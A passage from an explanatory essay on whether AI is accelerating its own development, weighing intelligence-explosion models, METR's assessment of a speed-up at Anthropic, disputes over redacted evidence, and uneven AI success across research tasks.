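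Tadepalli estimates how many times capability and efficiency each double when the total amount of research doubles. For an explosion, both figures have to exceed 1. He gets 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, though the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments. It can occur even though AI in his model never becomes able to do every research task. Chan and colleagues get more dramatic figures, such as a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half, by assuming that AI has taken over all of the research.

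### A steeper line

A graph of AI progress should show a vertical step if one missing algorithm suddenly raised ability, and a steepening line if AI gradually took over more research tasks. Both can happen together, because a breakthrough could also speed up later research.

In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. A research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but couldn't explain why it had lasted. The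 gradual account predicts this kind of increase in the rate of progress.

The estimate is less certain than the headline figure suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders also can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Salvaggio points out that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public (*Confronting the Limits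 of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). He also asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to, which is a fair question because METR found that human researchers still direct the work.

Even if AI speeds up research, the speed-up may not sustain itself. A company can get more research done by running more copies of its existing AI, but that takes more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

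The loop may have become stronger. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If productivity translated directly into research, and the new model was less than about five points better, the return would now exceed Cunningham and colleagues' 15%. But people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

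The closest thing to a sudden jump in the record came earlier, with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that these models brought a one-off jump in performance, after which performance improved two to three times as fast as before. The basic idea is simple and helped with mathematics, programming and science at once, which is some evidence that a simple discovery can improve many abilities together. But it worked because large language models had already learned a great deal, and the jump was far smaller than the one Byrnes expects from the missing core.

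Progress within AI research has been uneven too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. In a breakdown by type of task, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. These gaps show that an AI can take over part of a researcher's job before it can do the rest, but they don't prove that each task requires a separate ability, since some tasks are harder than others. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold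 for automated research.
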